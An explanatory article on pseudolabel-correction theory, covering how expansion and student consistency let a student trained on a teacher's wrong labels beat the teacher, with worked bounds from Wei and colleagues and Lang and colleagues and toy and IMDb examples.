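# Student consistency requirements in pseudolabel-correction guarantees

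## What do pseudolabel-correction guarantees claim, and where does the student come in?

Pseudolabel correction occurs when a machine learning model trained on partly wrong labels becomes more accurate than the labels themselves. These labels, called pseudolabels or weak labels, come from a teacher, which is another model or a simple rule, and nobody has checked them one by one. The model that learns from them is called the student. Pseudolabels are cheaper than hand-made labels, and practitioners have long used them instead for text, images and medical records. The student is often more accurate than the teacher, which is surprising because it sees no true labels and its training rewards agreement with the teacher's mistakes as much as with its correct labels.

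A pseudolabel-correction guarantee is a theorem that gives conditions under which a student must be more accurate than the teacher whose labels it learned from. Most of the theory discussed here comes from two papers. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proved such a theorem for self-training, where a model trained on labelled data labels unlabelled data and a fresh model then learns from those labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) allowed the teacher to be any fixed rule or model, including one far less capable than the student. The case of a less capable teacher became prominent for language models after *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models of the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller models, as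 a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The students generally outperformed their teachers, although the paper points out that they could have learned to imitate their teachers, including their errors.

### One rule, two students

Lang and colleagues give an example in which the task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. If the counts are equal, usually because neither word occurs, the rule leaves the review unlabelled. On the IMDb collection of reviews, half of which are positive, it labels about 6 per cent.

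Some of those labels are wrong. For example, one reviewer did not enjoy the film at all and found watching it "an incredible burden", but the rule labels the review positive.

Now train two students on the same labelled reviews. One is a bag-of-words classifier, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review, ignoring their order. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", an equally large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. Its score is then a multiple of the difference between the two counts, so it agrees with the teacher on every labelled review. As far as the training objective goes this is a perfect result. It is also useless, since the student is wrong on exactly the reviews where the rule is wrong, and a review with neither word gets a score of zero whatever its content. (A penalty on large weights during training could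 change this, so the training procedure matters too, and not only the type of model.)

The other student is also a linear classifier, but its input is an embedding rather than word counts. The embedding is a vector of numbers produced by SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that tends to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The "incredible burden" review should therefore be close to other complaints, many of which the rule labelled correctly. A linear classifier has one flat boundary, so it can't easily label a single complaint positive without getting some of the nearby complaints wrong. In the experiment by Lang and colleagues, this student did not reproduce the teacher's labels exactly, and it was more accurate than the teacher on negative reviews.

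The two students have the same teacher, data and training objective, but only one corrects any of the teacher's errors. So a theorem that depends only on the teacher's error rate and the data can't guarantee correction, because it would also have to hold for the bag-of-words student. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a 2020 bound by Fu and colleagues. In a simplified version of the film-review example, where the teacher is wrong on a share $\alpha$ of the labelled reviews, that bound limits the student's error to $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 36 per cent for a teacher that is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

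According to a summary of the theory in *Trust Functions* (2026), students inherit the teacher's systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data enables correction. That seems right but incomplete, because the bag-of-words student learns from the same reviews, with the same paraphrases around them, and still inherits every mistake.

### Errors that do not average out

There is a large older literature on learning from wrong labels, and it is natural to ask why it doesn't settle the matter. Its most familiar model is class-conditional noise: take the true label and flip it at random, with a probability that depends on the true class and on nothing else. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) gives the condition as

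$$P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i) = P(\tilde y = j \mid x,\, y = i),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ its true label and $\tilde y$ the noisy one. Once the true class is known, the text of a review carries no information about whether its label is wrong.

Errors of this kind are scattered across similar examples. If ten near-identical negative reviews each had a small, independent chance of being mislabeled, most of the ten labels would be right, and a learner that fits the general trend would recover the correct label. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) explains that with two classes and labels that are correct on average, a learner can get an optimal scoring function directly from the noisy labels, and the only remaining difficulty is choosing the cut-off.

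The film-review rule's label is a fixed function of the text, with no randomness. The rule mislabels the "incredible burden" review every time, and collecting more reviews of the same sort only adds more wrong labels. At any given input, the chance of an error is either 0 or 1. Lang and colleagues conclude that class-conditional noise is the wrong model for such a teacher. They doubt that even "instance-dependent" noise, where the flip probability varies with the input, is an apt description, since there is no random process. Burns and colleagues do use that term for the errors of their small models, but they agree that these errors are much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

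Another simplifying assumption in the weak-supervision literature is that, once the pseudolabel is known, the text holds no further information about the true label. Lang and colleagues object that training a student would then be pointless, because the pseudolabel would already contain everything the student could learn.

With averaging ruled out, correction has to come from relations between inputs, and the theorems need a vocabulary for those.

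### The terms

For an input $x$, let $f(x)$ be the student's label, $\tilde y(x)$ the pseudolabel and $y(x)$ the true label. Lang and colleagues state their result for one true class at a time. If that class is negative reviews, for example, $S$ is the set of negative reviews that the teacher labelled. It is split into $S^{good}$, where the pseudolabel is right, and $S^{bad}$, where it is wrong.

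The teacher error is the share of $S$ on which the teacher is wrong:

$$\alpha = P(S^{bad} \mid S).$$

The theory assumes that it lies strictly between 0 and 1/2. For the film-review rule, it is about 0.11 on negative reviews and 0.33 on positive ones, so it makes sense to treat the classes separately.

Disagreement with the teacher is the share of $S$ on which the student's label differs from the pseudolabel:

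$$\mathrm{err}(f, \tilde y \mid S) = P(f(x) \neq \tilde y(x) \mid x \in S).$$

Training lowers this number, but we care about the true error, $\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S)$, which replaces $\tilde y$ with $y$. Pseudolabel correction means $\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S) < \alpha$. This comparison excludes reviews without a pseudolabel. Lang and colleagues treat the student's accuracy on those reviews as a separate effect, "coverage expansion".

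The neighbourhood $\mathcal N(x)$ is the set of inputs that count as close to $x$. Closeness can be defined in any way that makes it mutual. For text, the neighbourhood could be all fluent paraphrases of $x$, or all texts whose embeddings lie within some distance of the embedding of $x$. Wei and colleagues define the allowed alterations of an input as everything within a small distance of some augmented copy of it, such as a transformed image. They call two inputs neighbours if their sets of alterations overlap. In both papers, the neighbours are possible inputs and need not occur in the training data. Wei and colleagues expect training examples to lie too far apart to be neighbours of one another.

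The "incredible burden" review is mislabelled, but it has a neighbour with the correct label. Lang and colleagues paraphrased it without "incredible", which left "a burden" and no pseudolabel. They then had GPT-4 rewrite it as "a horrible burden", which the rule correctly labels negative.

Expansion is the assumption that this happens on a large scale. In the form Lang and colleagues use for correction, it requires that for every set $U$ of correctly pseudolabelled inputs above some minimum size,

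$$P(\mathcal N(U) \mid S^{bad}) > c \, P(U \mid S^{good}).$$

Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 negative reviews and gets 100 of them wrong, and $c = 0.8$. Then the neighbours of any 450 of the 900 correctly labelled reviews, which is half of them, must together include more than 40 of the 100 mislabelled ones. The theorem only needs this to hold for sets that could be the reviews some student of the given type labels both correctly and consistently.

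Wei and colleagues define expansion a little differently. For every sufficiently small set $V$ within class $i$, they require

$$P_i(\mathcal N(V)) \geq \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\},$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution of inputs in that class. They apply this to sets no larger than the teacher's set of mistakes, and their theorem on pseudolabels needs $c > 3$. This does not make it a stricter version of a $c$ of 0.8. Lang and colleagues compare shares of two different sets, so if the whole of $S^{good}$ is among the sets that must expand, their $c$ has to stay below 1. Wei and colleagues compare a set with its own neighbourhood, and there a factor of 1 would mean no growth at all.

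Consistency is a property of the student: it gives an input and its neighbours the same label. Most of the papers call it robustness. Let

$$r(f, x) = P(f(x') \neq f(x) \mid x' \in \mathcal N(x))$$

be the share of neighbours of $x$ that receive a different label from $x$. The student is $\eta$-consistent at $x$ if $r(f,x) \leq \eta$, and the inconsistent share $\rho$ is the share of inputs in $S$ at which it is not. With $\eta = 0$ this is worst-case consistency, where a single dissenting neighbour is enough to count against $x$. A looser measure is the average flip rate $\gamma$, the probability that a random input and a random neighbour of it get different labels.

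The definition of consistency doesn't involve the true labels, so a classifier that calls every review negative is perfectly consistent. Consistency is useful only if neighbours belong to the same class, so the theorems also need a condition on the true labels. Wei and colleagues assume that the allowed alterations change the true label for at most a small share $\mu$ of inputs, a condition they call separation. Lang and colleagues count only neighbours within the same class, and in their experiment they removed paraphrases that changed the sentiment, as judged by a classifier trained on true labels.

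### The bound to beat

One guarantee comes for free. If the student is wrong about $x$, then either it agrees with a teacher that is wrong, or it disagrees with the teacher. Hence

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S) \leq \mathrm{err}(f, \tilde y \mid S) + \alpha.$$

This bound holds for any data and any student, so it can't show that the student corrects the teacher's errors. Its right-hand side is never below $\alpha$, and equals $\alpha$ only when the student copies the teacher exactly.

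In the earlier example of 1,000 negative reviews with 100 wrong pseudolabels, two students could each disagree with the teacher on 100 reviews. If the first student's disagreements all fall on the mislabelled reviews, it has no errors left. If the second student's all fall on correctly labelled reviews, it keeps the teacher's 100 mistakes and adds 100 of its own, for a true error of 20 per cent. Disagreement and teacher error are the same in both cases, so the trivial bound gives 20 per cent for both. A useful theorem therefore has to control where the disagreements fall.

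The expansion-based theorems all do this with two conditions on the student, that it fits the pseudolabels reasonably well and is consistent, and one on the data, that they expand. Wei and colleagues and Lang and colleagues use this combination, as does *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai and colleagues, 2021), where a penalty on inconsistency lets labels spread from one group of inputs to a neighbouring group. Fitting the pseudolabels makes the student right on most of $S^{good}$. Expansion links $S^{good}$ to $S^{bad}$, and consistency carries the correct labels across those links.

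All three are visible in the main bound of Lang and colleagues, here in its worst-case version ($\eta = 0$):

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S) \leq \mathrm{err}(f, \tilde y \mid S) + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}\,\rho.$$

The bound applies to any student of the given type whose disagreement and inconsistency are together small enough, however it was trained, but it does not guarantee that training will produce such a student. A practitioner without true labels also cannot simply compute the bound, because $\alpha$ and the split into classes both depend on those labels. It is better read as an explanation of when correction occurs than as a certificate for a particular model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) uses it roughly this way for a network that outlines cell nuclei in brain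 images, taking a student error below $\alpha$ as the sign of correction.

Compared with the trivial bound, expansion shrinks the contribution of $\alpha$ and can make it negative, while inconsistency adds a separate term that raises the bound. In the running example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $c = 0.8$, a disagreement of 0.1 and a fully consistent student ($\rho = 0$), the right-hand side is $0.1 + 0.1 \times (1 - 1.2) = 0.08$. The trivial bound for the same student is 0.2, and the teacher's error is 0.1.

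## Why is expansion not enough without a consistent student?

Expansion is a property of the data, not of the student. It means that mislabelled inputs have correctly labelled neighbours, but the student can still label those neighbours differently.

### Ten inputs

Suppose there are two possible labels, and ten equally likely inputs all have the same true label. The inputs form two groups of five, and two inputs are neighbours exactly when they are in the same group. In each group the teacher labels four inputs correctly and one incorrectly, so $\alpha = 0.2$.

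Expansion is nearly as strong as it can be here, with $c = 1$ (strictly, just below it) and no minimum set size. Any set of correctly labelled inputs within one group is at most half of $S^{good}$, and its neighbours include that group's mislabelled input, which is half of $S^{bad}$. A set with members in both groups has both mislabelled inputs as neighbours.

A consistent student has to give all five members of a group the same label. Labelling a group correctly costs it one disagreement with the teacher, and labelling it wrongly costs four. These are the possible results, with the student that copies the teacher added for comparison:

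| Student | Disagreement with the teacher | True error | Inconsistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| One group right, one wrong | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Both groups wrong | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Copy of the teacher | 0% | 20% | 100% |

The consistent student that fits the pseudolabels best labels all ten inputs correctly, including the two that the teacher got wrong. The copying student keeps both mistakes, but it fits the pseudolabels even better, so it scores higher on a training objective that rewards only fit. It is inconsistent at every input, because the four correctly labelled members of each group each have one neighbour with the other label, and the mislabelled fifth has four. The data and the expansion factor are the same in every row of the table.

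For $c = 1$ and a fully consistent student, the tighter form of the bound by Lang and colleagues reduces to

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S) \leq \frac{\mathrm{err}(f, \tilde y \mid S) - \alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}.$$

The three consistent students meet it exactly. With one group wrong, for example, it gives $(0.5 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.5$.

Blum and Mitchell proved this special case in 1998, long before the rest of the theory was developed. They studied co-training, where every input has two parts, or "views", and the student receives only one of them. To sort web pages by topic, for example, the teacher might use the links that point to a page and the student the words on it. Lang and colleagues count two pages as neighbours if the student's view of them is identical. The student must give such pages the same label, so it is perfectly consistent however it is trained. If the two views are also independent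 within each class, then $c = 1$, and no student can get its disagreement with the teacher below $\alpha$, so none can copy the teacher. The same would be true of the ten inputs above if the student received only each input's group.

Most students see the whole input, and for them consistency has to come from somewhere else.

### What one link does

The proof by Lang and colleagues rests on a single step, which is easiest to follow under worst-case consistency. Let $x'$ be an input in $S^{good}$ that the student labels correctly and at which it is consistent. Let $x$ be a neighbour of $x'$ in $S^{bad}$, so the teacher is wrong about $x$. Then

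$$f(x) = f(x') = y(x') = y(x).$$

- $f(x) = f(x')$, because the student is consistent at $x'$ and so gives none of its neighbours a different label.
- $f(x') = y(x')$, because the student is right about $x'$.
- $y(x') = y(x)$, because both inputs belong to the same true class.

So the student labels $x$ correctly, although the teacher mislabels it. In the film-review example, $x$ is the review with "an incredible burden" and $x'$ is its paraphrase with "a horrible burden". A student that labels the paraphrase correctly and is consistent there must also label the original correctly.

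Only the first equality uses consistency, and without it nothing follows about $f(x)$. This equality fails for the bag-of-words student. The student correctly labels the "horrible" version negative, but replacing that word with "incredible" flips the sign of its score, even though the two reviews are still linked.

Most of the links run through inputs that nobody has collected, so spreading labels directly from one training example to the next is not a practical way to avoid a condition on the student. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with pictures from BigGAN, an image generator. When they searched everything the generator could produce, they found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images, but the nearest pictures in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. A method that works only with the training examples would need enough of them to include such neighbours,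 and that number grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. A trained student assigns a label to every possible input, so it can carry a label across a link that the training set doesn't contain, provided it is consistent there.

### From one link to a share of the mistakes

Let $V$ be the set of all inputs in $S^{good}$ that the student labels correctly and at which it is consistent. By the chain of equalities, the student is right about every neighbour of $V$ in $S^{bad}$. If $V$ makes up more than a share $q$ of $S^{good}$, where $q$ is the size below which sets need not expand, expansion gives

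$$P(f(x) = y(x) \mid x \in S^{bad}) \;\geq\; P(\mathcal N(V) \mid S^{bad}) \;\geq\; c\,P(V \mid S^{good}).$$

The left-hand side of this inequality is the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects. Lang and colleagues remark that the inequality is already a pseudolabel-correction result, and the rest of their proof converts it into a bound on the student's total error.

The fit to the pseudolabels is what makes $V$ large. Where the teacher is right and the student is wrong, the two disagree. So every input in $S^{good}$ that is missing from $V$ is either a disagreement or an inconsistency. The tighter theorem assumes that these two problems together affect at most a share $1 - q - \alpha$ of $S$. Since $S^{good}$ is a share $1 - \alpha$ of $S$, it follows that

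$$P(V \mid S^{good}) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1 - q - \alpha}{1 - \alpha} = \frac{q}{1 - \alpha},$$

which is more than $q$, so $V$ is large enough to expand. (The published proof multiplies by $1 - \alpha$ at this point where it should divide. The result survives the repair. If $q = 0$, $V$ might be empty, but then the inequality above it holds trivially.)

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 negative reviews are mislabelled. Suppose that $c = 0.8$, $q$ is small enough to ignore, and a fully consistent student disagrees with the teacher on 100 reviews. In the worst case, all 100 disagreements are on correctly labelled reviews, which leaves 800 of those 900 in $V$. The neighbours of those 800 include more than $0.8 \times 800/900$, or 71 per cent, of the mislabelled reviews, so the student corrects at least 72 of them.

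But each correction is also a disagreement with the teacher. If 72 of the 100 disagreements are corrections, at most 28 can fall on correctly labelled reviews, so $V$ has at least 872 members and there must be more than 72 corrections. When we repeat this argument, the number of corrections converges to about 78. That leaves about 22 of the teacher's mistakes in place and adds at most 22 new ones, for a true error of about 4.4 per cent. The tighter theorem gives the same number, whereas the simplified bound gave 8 per cent for this student.

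### How inconsistent a copying student has to be

Reversing the same chain gives a lower bound on the inconsistency of any student that copies its teacher. Such a student is right on all of $S^{good}$ and wrong on all of $S^{bad}$, so its set $V$ is the part of $S^{good}$ where it is consistent.

Suppose $V$ were more than a share $q$ of $S^{good}$. With any $c$ above zero, expansion would then guarantee that some input in $V$ has a neighbour in $S^{bad}$. The student would have to be right about that neighbour, but it copies the teacher, so it is wrong there. This is a contradiction, and $V$ is at most a share $q$ of $S^{good}$. The student is inconsistent on the remainder, and so

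$$\rho \geq (1 - \alpha)(1 - q).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $q = 0.1$, a copying student is inconsistent on at least 81 per cent of the inputs, or 810 of the 1,000 reviews.

For the ten-input class, where $q = 0$, the formula gives 80 per cent, but the actual figure is 100. The missing 20 per cent are the teacher's mistakes. A student that copies the teacher is also inconsistent at any mislabelled input with a correctly labelled neighbour. If $S^{good}$ as a whole is among the sets that must expand, more than a share $c$ of $S^{bad}$ has such neighbours, which raises the limit by $c\alpha$. When $c = 1$, this increase accounts for the missing 20 per cent.

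The limit also explains how the theorem excludes students that copy the pseudolabels. It expands to $1 - q - \alpha + \alpha q$, which for any $q$ above zero exceeds $1 - q - \alpha$, the theorem's maximum for disagreement and inconsistency combined. A student that fits the pseudolabels perfectly is therefore too inconsistent to qualify. At $q = 0$ the two quantities are equal, and a copying student that only just qualifies gets a bound of exactly $\alpha$, so the theorem guarantees no correction.

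This limit applies to the worst-case version of consistency. If inputs came in groups of a hundred with one mislabelled input in each, a copying student would be inconsistent at all hundred. Yet at 99 of them, only one neighbour in 99 would have a different label, and the student's average flip rate would be 2 per cent, so it would appear very consistent by a looser measure. The argument therefore shows that copying is incompatible with worst-case consistency, but not how easily testing a student on a few random paraphrases would reveal the inconsistency.

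Other things besides consistency could also stop a student from copying its teacher. Lang and colleagues cite a 2021 distillation study by Stanton and colleagues, which found that students often fail to match their teachers exactly even when they have the capacity to, possibly because of how training works. Lang and colleagues say their own assumptions try to capture whatever structure prevents an exact fit, whether it comes from the type of model or from the training process. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student has too few pseudolabelled examples to reproduce its teacher. Timing can matter too. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a small network that corrects labels early in training but can lose some of the benefit if training goes on too long. Within the expansion-based theory, however, consistency is what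 prevents copying, and *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) likewise says that correction happens if the student is "locally consistent".

### Consistency without fit

A student that calls every film review negative is a constant classifier, perfectly consistent but useless. On the labelled negative reviews in the IMDb experiment, it makes no errors and disagrees with the teacher only on the 11 per cent that the teacher gets wrong. On the labelled positive reviews, it is always wrong and disagrees with the teacher on 67 per cent. It is fully consistent in both classes, but it fails the fit condition for positive reviews, which requires that disagreement and inconsistency together affect at most $0.67 - q$ of the inputs. The student's disagreement alone exceeds that limit for any $q$ above zero.

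The condition must apply to each true class separately, because the totals can suggest pseudolabel correction even when the student has not learned to tell the classes apart. Suppose there are 950 negative reviews and 50 positive ones, and the teacher is wrong on 10 per cent of each. The always-negative student disagrees with the teacher on 95 negative reviews and 45 positive ones, which is 14 per cent overall. Its true error is 5 per cent, half the teacher's.

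The problem is more obvious when there are no pseudolabels to fit. Wei and colleagues also study a purely unsupervised version of their method, which looks for the classifier with the lowest inconsistent share. A constant classifier would be a perfect solution because its inconsistent share is zero. They exclude it by requiring that the share of inputs assigned to each label be more than $\max\{2/(c-1),\, 2\}$ times the classifier's inconsistent share. A constant classifier fails this requirement because it leaves at least one label unused, and that label's share of zero does not exceed the threshold, which is also zero.

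Even with that constraint, their guarantee covers only how the classifier groups the inputs. The classifier might call every negative review positive and every positive review negative, because swapping the two labels everywhere doesn't affect consistency. Although some of the pseudolabels are wrong, they indicate which group is positive and which is negative.

### When the wrong label has the majority

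A student that is consistent and fits the pseudolabels well can also be wrong. In this example, the ten inputs and the teacher's two mistakes are the same as before, but the groups are different. One group has seven members, all with correct pseudolabels. The other has three, and the teacher is wrong about two of them.

The best-fitting consistent student labels the large group correctly, in full agreement with the teacher. In the small group, the correct label would disagree with the teacher on two inputs and the wrong label on only one, so the student chooses the wrong label. It disagrees with the teacher on 10 per cent of all inputs, and its true error is 30 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the teacher or for a student that copied it. Consistency caused the extra error by making the student override the one correct pseudolabel in the small group.

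In *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, a label might spread from poodles eating dog food to Labradors eating meat, and the consistency penalty is the same whether or not that label is right. Expansion rules out the case where the label is wrong, but it fails in the new arrangement because the seven inputs in the large group are 7/8 of $S^{good}$ and none of them has a mislabelled neighbour. Setting $q$ at 7/8 would exempt that set, but then $1 - q - \alpha$ is negative and no student qualifies for the theorem.

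Wei and colleagues warn that a student could amplify the teacher's mistakes. Their proof follows the links between neighbours in the opposite direction from that of Lang and colleagues, starting from a mislabelled input $x'$ that the student also gets wrong. Let $x$ be a neighbour of the same class with a correct pseudolabel. Because they are neighbours, $x$ and $x'$ share some altered version $z$. If the student is consistent at both inputs, then $f(x) = f(z) = f(x')$, so it also gets $x$ wrong and disagrees with the teacher there. A consistent student that fails to correct a mistake must therefore disagree with the teacher on such neighbours.

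Let $e$ be the teacher's overall error and $v$ the share of inputs on which teacher and student are both wrong. Expansion gives those inputs a neighbourhood of at least $cv$. At most $e$ of that can consist of the teacher's other mistakes, so at least $cv - e$ has correct pseudolabels that the student contradicts. The student also disagrees with the teacher on the $e - v$ that it corrected. Its total disagreement is then at least

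$$(cv - e) + (e - v) = (c - 1)\,v.$$

If the student's disagreement is no higher than $e$, which a perfectly accurate student would achieve, then $v$ is at most $e/(c-1)$. The student has corrected at least $e - e/(c-1)$, and this uses up all but $e/(c-1)$ of its disagreements, so it can have added no more than that in new mistakes. Its true error is at most

$$\frac{2e}{c-1}.$$

This is below $e$ only if $c$ is greater than 3, which is why they require it. The requirement also means that the teacher has to be wrong on less than a third of every class, because a set that contains a third of a class can't have a neighbourhood more than three times its size within that class.

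The original ten-input class, with its two groups of five, does not meet this requirement, even though consistency works perfectly there. Two correctly labelled inputs from the same group have a neighbourhood of five, which is an expansion factor of only 2.5. Wei and colleagues also prove a relaxed version that covers this example, because it requires only subsets of the teacher's mistakes to expand. Each mislabelled input has four correctly labelled neighbours, so keeping a wrong label creates four disagreements, while correcting it creates one. In the group of three, however, keeping both wrong labels creates one disagreement, while correcting them creates two.

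Something like this contrast appears in the IMDb experiment. Lang and colleagues measured an expansion factor of 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. On negative reviews, the embedding-based student's error rate was 4 per cent, compared with the teacher's 11 per cent. On positive reviews, it was 35 per cent, compared with 33 per cent, so there was no net correction. The student disagreed with the teacher on 12 per cent of negative reviews and 29 per cent of positive ones. Because there are only two labels, these rates imply that about four in five disagreements on negative reviews were corrections, while slightly more than half of those on positive reviews were new mistakes. These shares are approximate because each error and disagreement rate is the worst of five training runs.

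## How is consistency written into a training objective with a guarantee?

Wei and colleagues add a penalty for inconsistency to keep a student from simply copying its teacher, and they weight it so that the whole objective is an upper bound on the student's true error. Nobody can measure that error without true labels, but training can lower the bound.

### What the penalty measures

In symbols, the set of allowed alterations of an input $x$ is

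$$\mathcal B(x) = \{x' : \|x' - T(x)\| \leq r \text{ for some } T \in \mathcal T\},$$

where $r$ is a small distance and $\mathcal T$ is the collection of augmentations, such as cropping or recolouring a photograph. Without augmentation, $\mathcal B(x)$ is just a ball of radius $r$ around $x$. The consistency loss is the share of inputs with at least one alteration that the student labels differently:

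$$R(f) = P\big(f(x') \neq f(x) \text{ for some } x' \in \mathcal B(x)\big).$$

This is the inconsistent share in its worst-case form, but measured over the alterations of $x$ and not over its neighbours.

Two neighbours share an altered version, so a student that is consistent at both gives them the same label. Without augmentation, consistency up to a distance of $r$ therefore ensures agreement between inputs up to $2r$ apart. This argument requires the student to be consistent at both neighbours, whereas the proof by Lang and colleagues requires it at only one, because consistency there covers the neighbours themselves.

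The objective doesn't involve neighbours, which appear only in the proof. We can check whether the student is consistent at $x$ using only $x$ and its alterations, so it doesn't matter that the training set contains hardly any neighbouring pairs.

### What the data and the teacher must satisfy

The teacher's error in its worst class, $\bar a$, must be below 1/3. Within each class, every set that makes up at most a fraction $\bar a$ of the class must expand by a factor $\bar c > 3$. The bounds of Wei and colleagues use $c = \min\{\bar c,\, 1/\bar a\}$, so $c$ is at most 10 when the teacher's worst-class error is 10 per cent.

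The theorem limits teacher error, and an unlabelled input counts as an error, so the theorem is hard to use with rules that leave many inputs unlabelled. Lang and colleagues show that applying it directly requires pseudolabels on at least two thirds of all inputs, but their film-review rule labels about 6 per cent.

In high dimensions, tiny alterations can be enough to give an expansion factor above 3. In one example by Wei and colleagues, each class is a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions whose typical points lie about 1 from the centre. The example uses no augmentation, only alterations of size up to $r = 3/(2\sqrt d)$, which is 0.015 for 10,000 dimensions. Any set containing at most 16 per cent of a class then has a neighbourhood at least six times its size, so a teacher with an error of up to 16 per cent in each class would qualify.

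The evidence is more limited for realistic images. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on BigGAN pictures, and it misclassified 6.3 per cent of them. They then searched for a misclassified picture close to each of 2,000 pictures. For a fifth of the 2,000, they found one within a distance equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.024 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The neighbourhood of the classifier's mistakes is therefore about 3.2 times the size of the set of mistakes, which is just large enough for the assumption. But this ratio is only for the set of all mistakes, while the assumption covers every set of that size or smaller in every class.

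The remaining assumption is separation, which requires the true labelling $y$, treated as a classifier, to have a small consistency loss, $R(y) < \mu$. Wei and colleagues expect $\mu$ to be negligible in high dimensions.

### The objective, the lemma and the theorem

Write $D$ for the student's disagreement with the teacher over all inputs, and $e$ for the teacher's overall error. The objective is

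$$\mathcal L(f) = \frac{c+1}{c-1}\,D + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,R(f) - e.$$

The central lemma is that $\mathrm{err}(f, y) \leq \mathcal L(f)$ for every classifier $f$, including one that training has not fully optimised.

The theorem follows from the lemma in one step. Suppose that the true labelling were itself a student. It would disagree with the teacher on exactly the share $e$, and its consistency loss would be less than $\mu$, so its value of $\mathcal L$ would be at most

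$$\frac{c+1}{c-1}\,e + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu - e = \frac{2}{c-1}\,e + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

A student $\hat f$ that minimises the objective can't have a higher value than this, as long as the true labelling is one of the classifiers that training can choose from. By the lemma, its true error can't be higher either:

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat f, y) \leq \frac{2}{c-1}\,e + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

With $c = 6$, a teacher error of 10 per cent and a negligible $\mu$, the student's error is at most 4 per cent.

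### Where the weights come from

The lemma uses the same kind of counting as the argument for a fully consistent student, but allows for inputs where consistency fails. For one class, let $v$ be the share of inputs on which teacher and student are both wrong, and $v_0$ the part of $v$ where the student is also consistent.

As shown earlier, a fully consistent student must disagree with the teacher on at least $(c-1)v$ of the inputs. The same argument applies here to $v_0$, except that each counted input may be one where the student is inconsistent instead of one where it disagrees with the teacher.

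Since disagreements and inconsistencies together can't affect more than $D + R$ of the inputs,

$$D + R \geq (c-1)\,v_0.$$

This limits $v_0$ to $(D+R)/(c-1)$. The student may also keep some of the teacher's mistakes at inputs where it is inconsistent, but only up to a share $R$, so

$$v \leq \frac{D+R}{c-1} + R.$$

The last step is to count the new mistakes. Correcting $e - v$ of the teacher's mistakes takes up that many disagreements, which leaves at most $D - (e - v)$ for inputs where the teacher was right. The student's total error is therefore at most

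$$v + D - (e - v) = 2v + D - e.$$

Substituting the limit on $v$ gives exactly $\mathcal L(f)$. For several classes, Wei and colleagues apply the bound to each class and average the results.

The factor of 2 is there because each mistake the student keeps is itself an error and also leaves one more disagreement available for a new error elsewhere. Inconsistency also enters the limit on $v$ twice, so it counts for more than disagreement. Suppose a class has 1,000 inputs, the teacher is wrong on 100, $c = 6$, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 100. The lemma's upper bound is 40 errors if the student is fully consistent and 88 if it is inconsistent at 20 inputs.

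### Why the weights depend on expansion

A practitioner doesn't need to know $e$ to minimise the objective, because subtracting a constant has no effect on which student comes out best. But $c$ does matter, as it determines the price of inconsistency relative to disagreement. Dividing one coefficient by the other gives a relative weight of

$$\frac{2c}{c+1}.$$

If the weight is too low, copying the teacher can again score best. By the lemma, a student that copies its teacher must be inconsistent on at least a share $e(c-1)/c$ of the inputs, and in the worst case on exactly that share. If $\mu$ is negligible and the relative weight is below $c/(c-1)$, which is 1.2 for $c = 6$, this worst-case student scores better than the true labelling.

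In practice this dependence on $c$ is milder than it looks. The relative weight is 1.5 at $c = 3$ and approaches 2 as $c$ grows, so it can only vary within that range. A practitioner who doesn't know $c$ could simply use 2. Repeating the one-step argument with that weight gives a bound of

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,e + \frac{2(c+1)}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

which for $c = 6$ means $2.8\mu$ where the theorem has $2.4\mu$. It is much more important to know whether $c$ is above 3 at all, and the objective can't reveal that.

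### When an alteration changes the true label

Suppose the task is to recognise handwritten digits and the augmentations include large rotations. A 6 turned upside down is a 9. A student that is consistent at that 6 must give both images the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. The objective penalises the true labelling because it gives the two images different labels.

$\mu$ sets a floor on the bound because the proof compares the trained student with the true labelling, which can itself incur a penalty of up to $2c\mu/(c-1)$. Even if the teacher made no mistakes, the bound would still be more than $2\mu$. More training data or a better optimiser would not lower it, because the penalty conflicts with the task. At $c = 6$ and a teacher error of 10 per cent, a $\mu$ of 2.5 per cent is enough to raise the bound to the teacher's own error.

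Choosing the alterations therefore involves a trade-off. Wei and colleagues note that stronger augmentation enlarges the neighbourhoods and so increases $c$, which they suggest may explain why aggressive augmentation works well in representation learning. But it can also increase $\mu$. With a teacher error of 10 per cent, raising $c$ from 6 to 9 lowers the first term of the bound from 4 to 2.5 per cent, but a simultaneous rise in $\mu$ from zero to 0.7 per cent cancels that gain.

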